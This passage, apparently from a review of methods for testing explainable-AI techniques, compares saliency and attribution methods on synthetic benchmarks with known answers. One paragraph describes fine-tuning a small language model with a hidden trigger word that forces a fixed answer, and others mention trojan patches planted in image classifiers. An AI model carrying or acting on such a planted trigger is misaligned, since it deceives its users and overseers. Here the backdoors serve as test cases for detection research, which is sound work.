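Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish explicitly between an answer key for the data and one for the model, and choose the second. They start from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds whose beaks, wings, feet and other parts someone can remove without damaging the background. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered birds are familiar to the network. The correct score for part $j$ is the change in the trained network's output when that part is missing:

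$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

This score describes the network even if the network has learned the wrong rule or is often mistaken. Strictly speaking, the score isn't known in advance, because it comes from a removal test on a model trained for such removals. Removing one part at a time also gives no credit to parts that can substitute for each other, as in the example of the two black sheep.

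Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and into curves that trace the distance from the centre to the outline. They added a table of numbers with three features and tested nine methods. These are some of the results for similarity to the correct scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Method | Silhouettes | Curves | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
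| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

No method did well on all the data it could handle. On the silhouettes, the results also depend on the measure used. LIME has the lowest similarity in the table, but it scored 0.932 on a measure of how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant places. Gradients scored 0.500 on that measure, no better than chance.

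The gradient's excellent result for the table follows largely from how the correct score is defined. Each feature takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the correct score is the change in output when the feature goes down by one step. For such a small step, this change is almost exactly the gradient divided by 100. Integrated Gradients instead measures each feature's contribution to the change in output between a baseline of zeros and the actual input, and it gets a lower score.

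### Networks with hand-written weights

The most direct way to know how a network works is to write its weights by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, much as programmers write small tests for single functions. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, some features switch off the effect of others, and in a third, the weight of one feature depends on the value of another. Two more compute logical AND and OR. Each network is perfectly accurate on data made for it.

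The table shows the mean squared error between each method's scores and the expected ones, so lower is better. All the methods shown were correct on the plain weighted sum.

| Method | Switching off | Changing weights | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
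| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the gradient methods' errors in the first column to zero gradients. When one feature switches off another, the gradient through the hidden unit between them is zero, so both features get a score of zero. In networks trained on the same task, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060, perhaps because training spreads the behaviour over many units. A hand-written network can therefore be harder for a saliency method than a trained one.

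Writing a network's weights by hand establishes what it computes, but not how much credit each input should get for the output. Lee and colleagues derived the expected scores by setting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. Shapley value sampling estimates a quantity with its own exact definition, so some of its errors against those scores may only reflect the difference between the two definitions.

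One of their tests avoids this problem. It uses a classifier in which some inputs add the same amount to the raw score of every class. Softmax cancels this amount, so these inputs can't affect the probabilities and should get no credit under any reasonable definition. Nearly all methods passed. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9, which Lee and colleagues traced to Captum, a widely used software library, mistakenly normalising the scores in the wrong case. After they corrected this, the error was zero.

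Other tests left more doubt about what the model had learned to rely on in training. They used images of shapes on textured backgrounds that had no connection with the label. About 95% of the saliency scores fell on the shape for a convolutional network, and about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer classified 82% of the images correctly. Its maps may be worse, or the transformer may have used the background, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

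For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, to give a fixed one-token answer whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions and measured how much of each attribution method's score fell on the trigger. In the version that gave the fixed answer more reliably, leaving out one word at a time scored a perfect 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669, LIME 0.367 and Integrated Gradients 0.040. The methods ranked in the same order in the other version, but the best score was 0.078. The more reliable version, where the model's reliance on the trigger is clearest, is also the less natural model because it lost more of its ability at other tasks.

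### From planted marks to natural features

Success on planted marks may not carry over to the features that networks learn by themselves. Results already differ a great deal between artificial settings. Grad-CAM was among the best methods for Yang and Kim's pasted objects, SHAP for Zhou and colleagues' altered birds, and occlusion for Casper and colleagues' patches. *AGOP-IxG* also found that no method was best in every setting of its controlled tests on tabular data.

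Planted marks tend to be compact, and the network depends on them unusually strongly, whereas natural evidence is often spread over many weak clues. Casper and colleagues also planted more realistic trojans by changing the labels of photographs that happened to contain a fork, an apple, a sandwich or a donut. These worked on only 31% to 43% of test images, compared with at least 92% for the patches. The saliency tests did not include them, so the results are weak evidence about triggers of this kind.

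Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is reasonable when the method has to locate a pasted dog, which is large and distinct, but less convincing for faint noise or a slight change of hue, which may be harder to locate than anything in an ordinary photograph. Haufe and colleagues also see benchmarks with known answers mainly as a way to find failures, because no set of artificial cases can cover every real situation.

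Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers examine a network, they train another one on similar data with a planted feature of the kind they are worried about, and check that their saliency method finds it. A hospital that fears its network relies on printed dates could plant dates, and would learn more from this than from a benchmark on birds. If the method misses the planted dates, the hospital shouldn't conclude that the real network ignores dates just because its maps don't highlight them. If it finds them, the hospital has evidence that the method can detect reliance on dates of that size and contrast, though only in a similar network with different weights.
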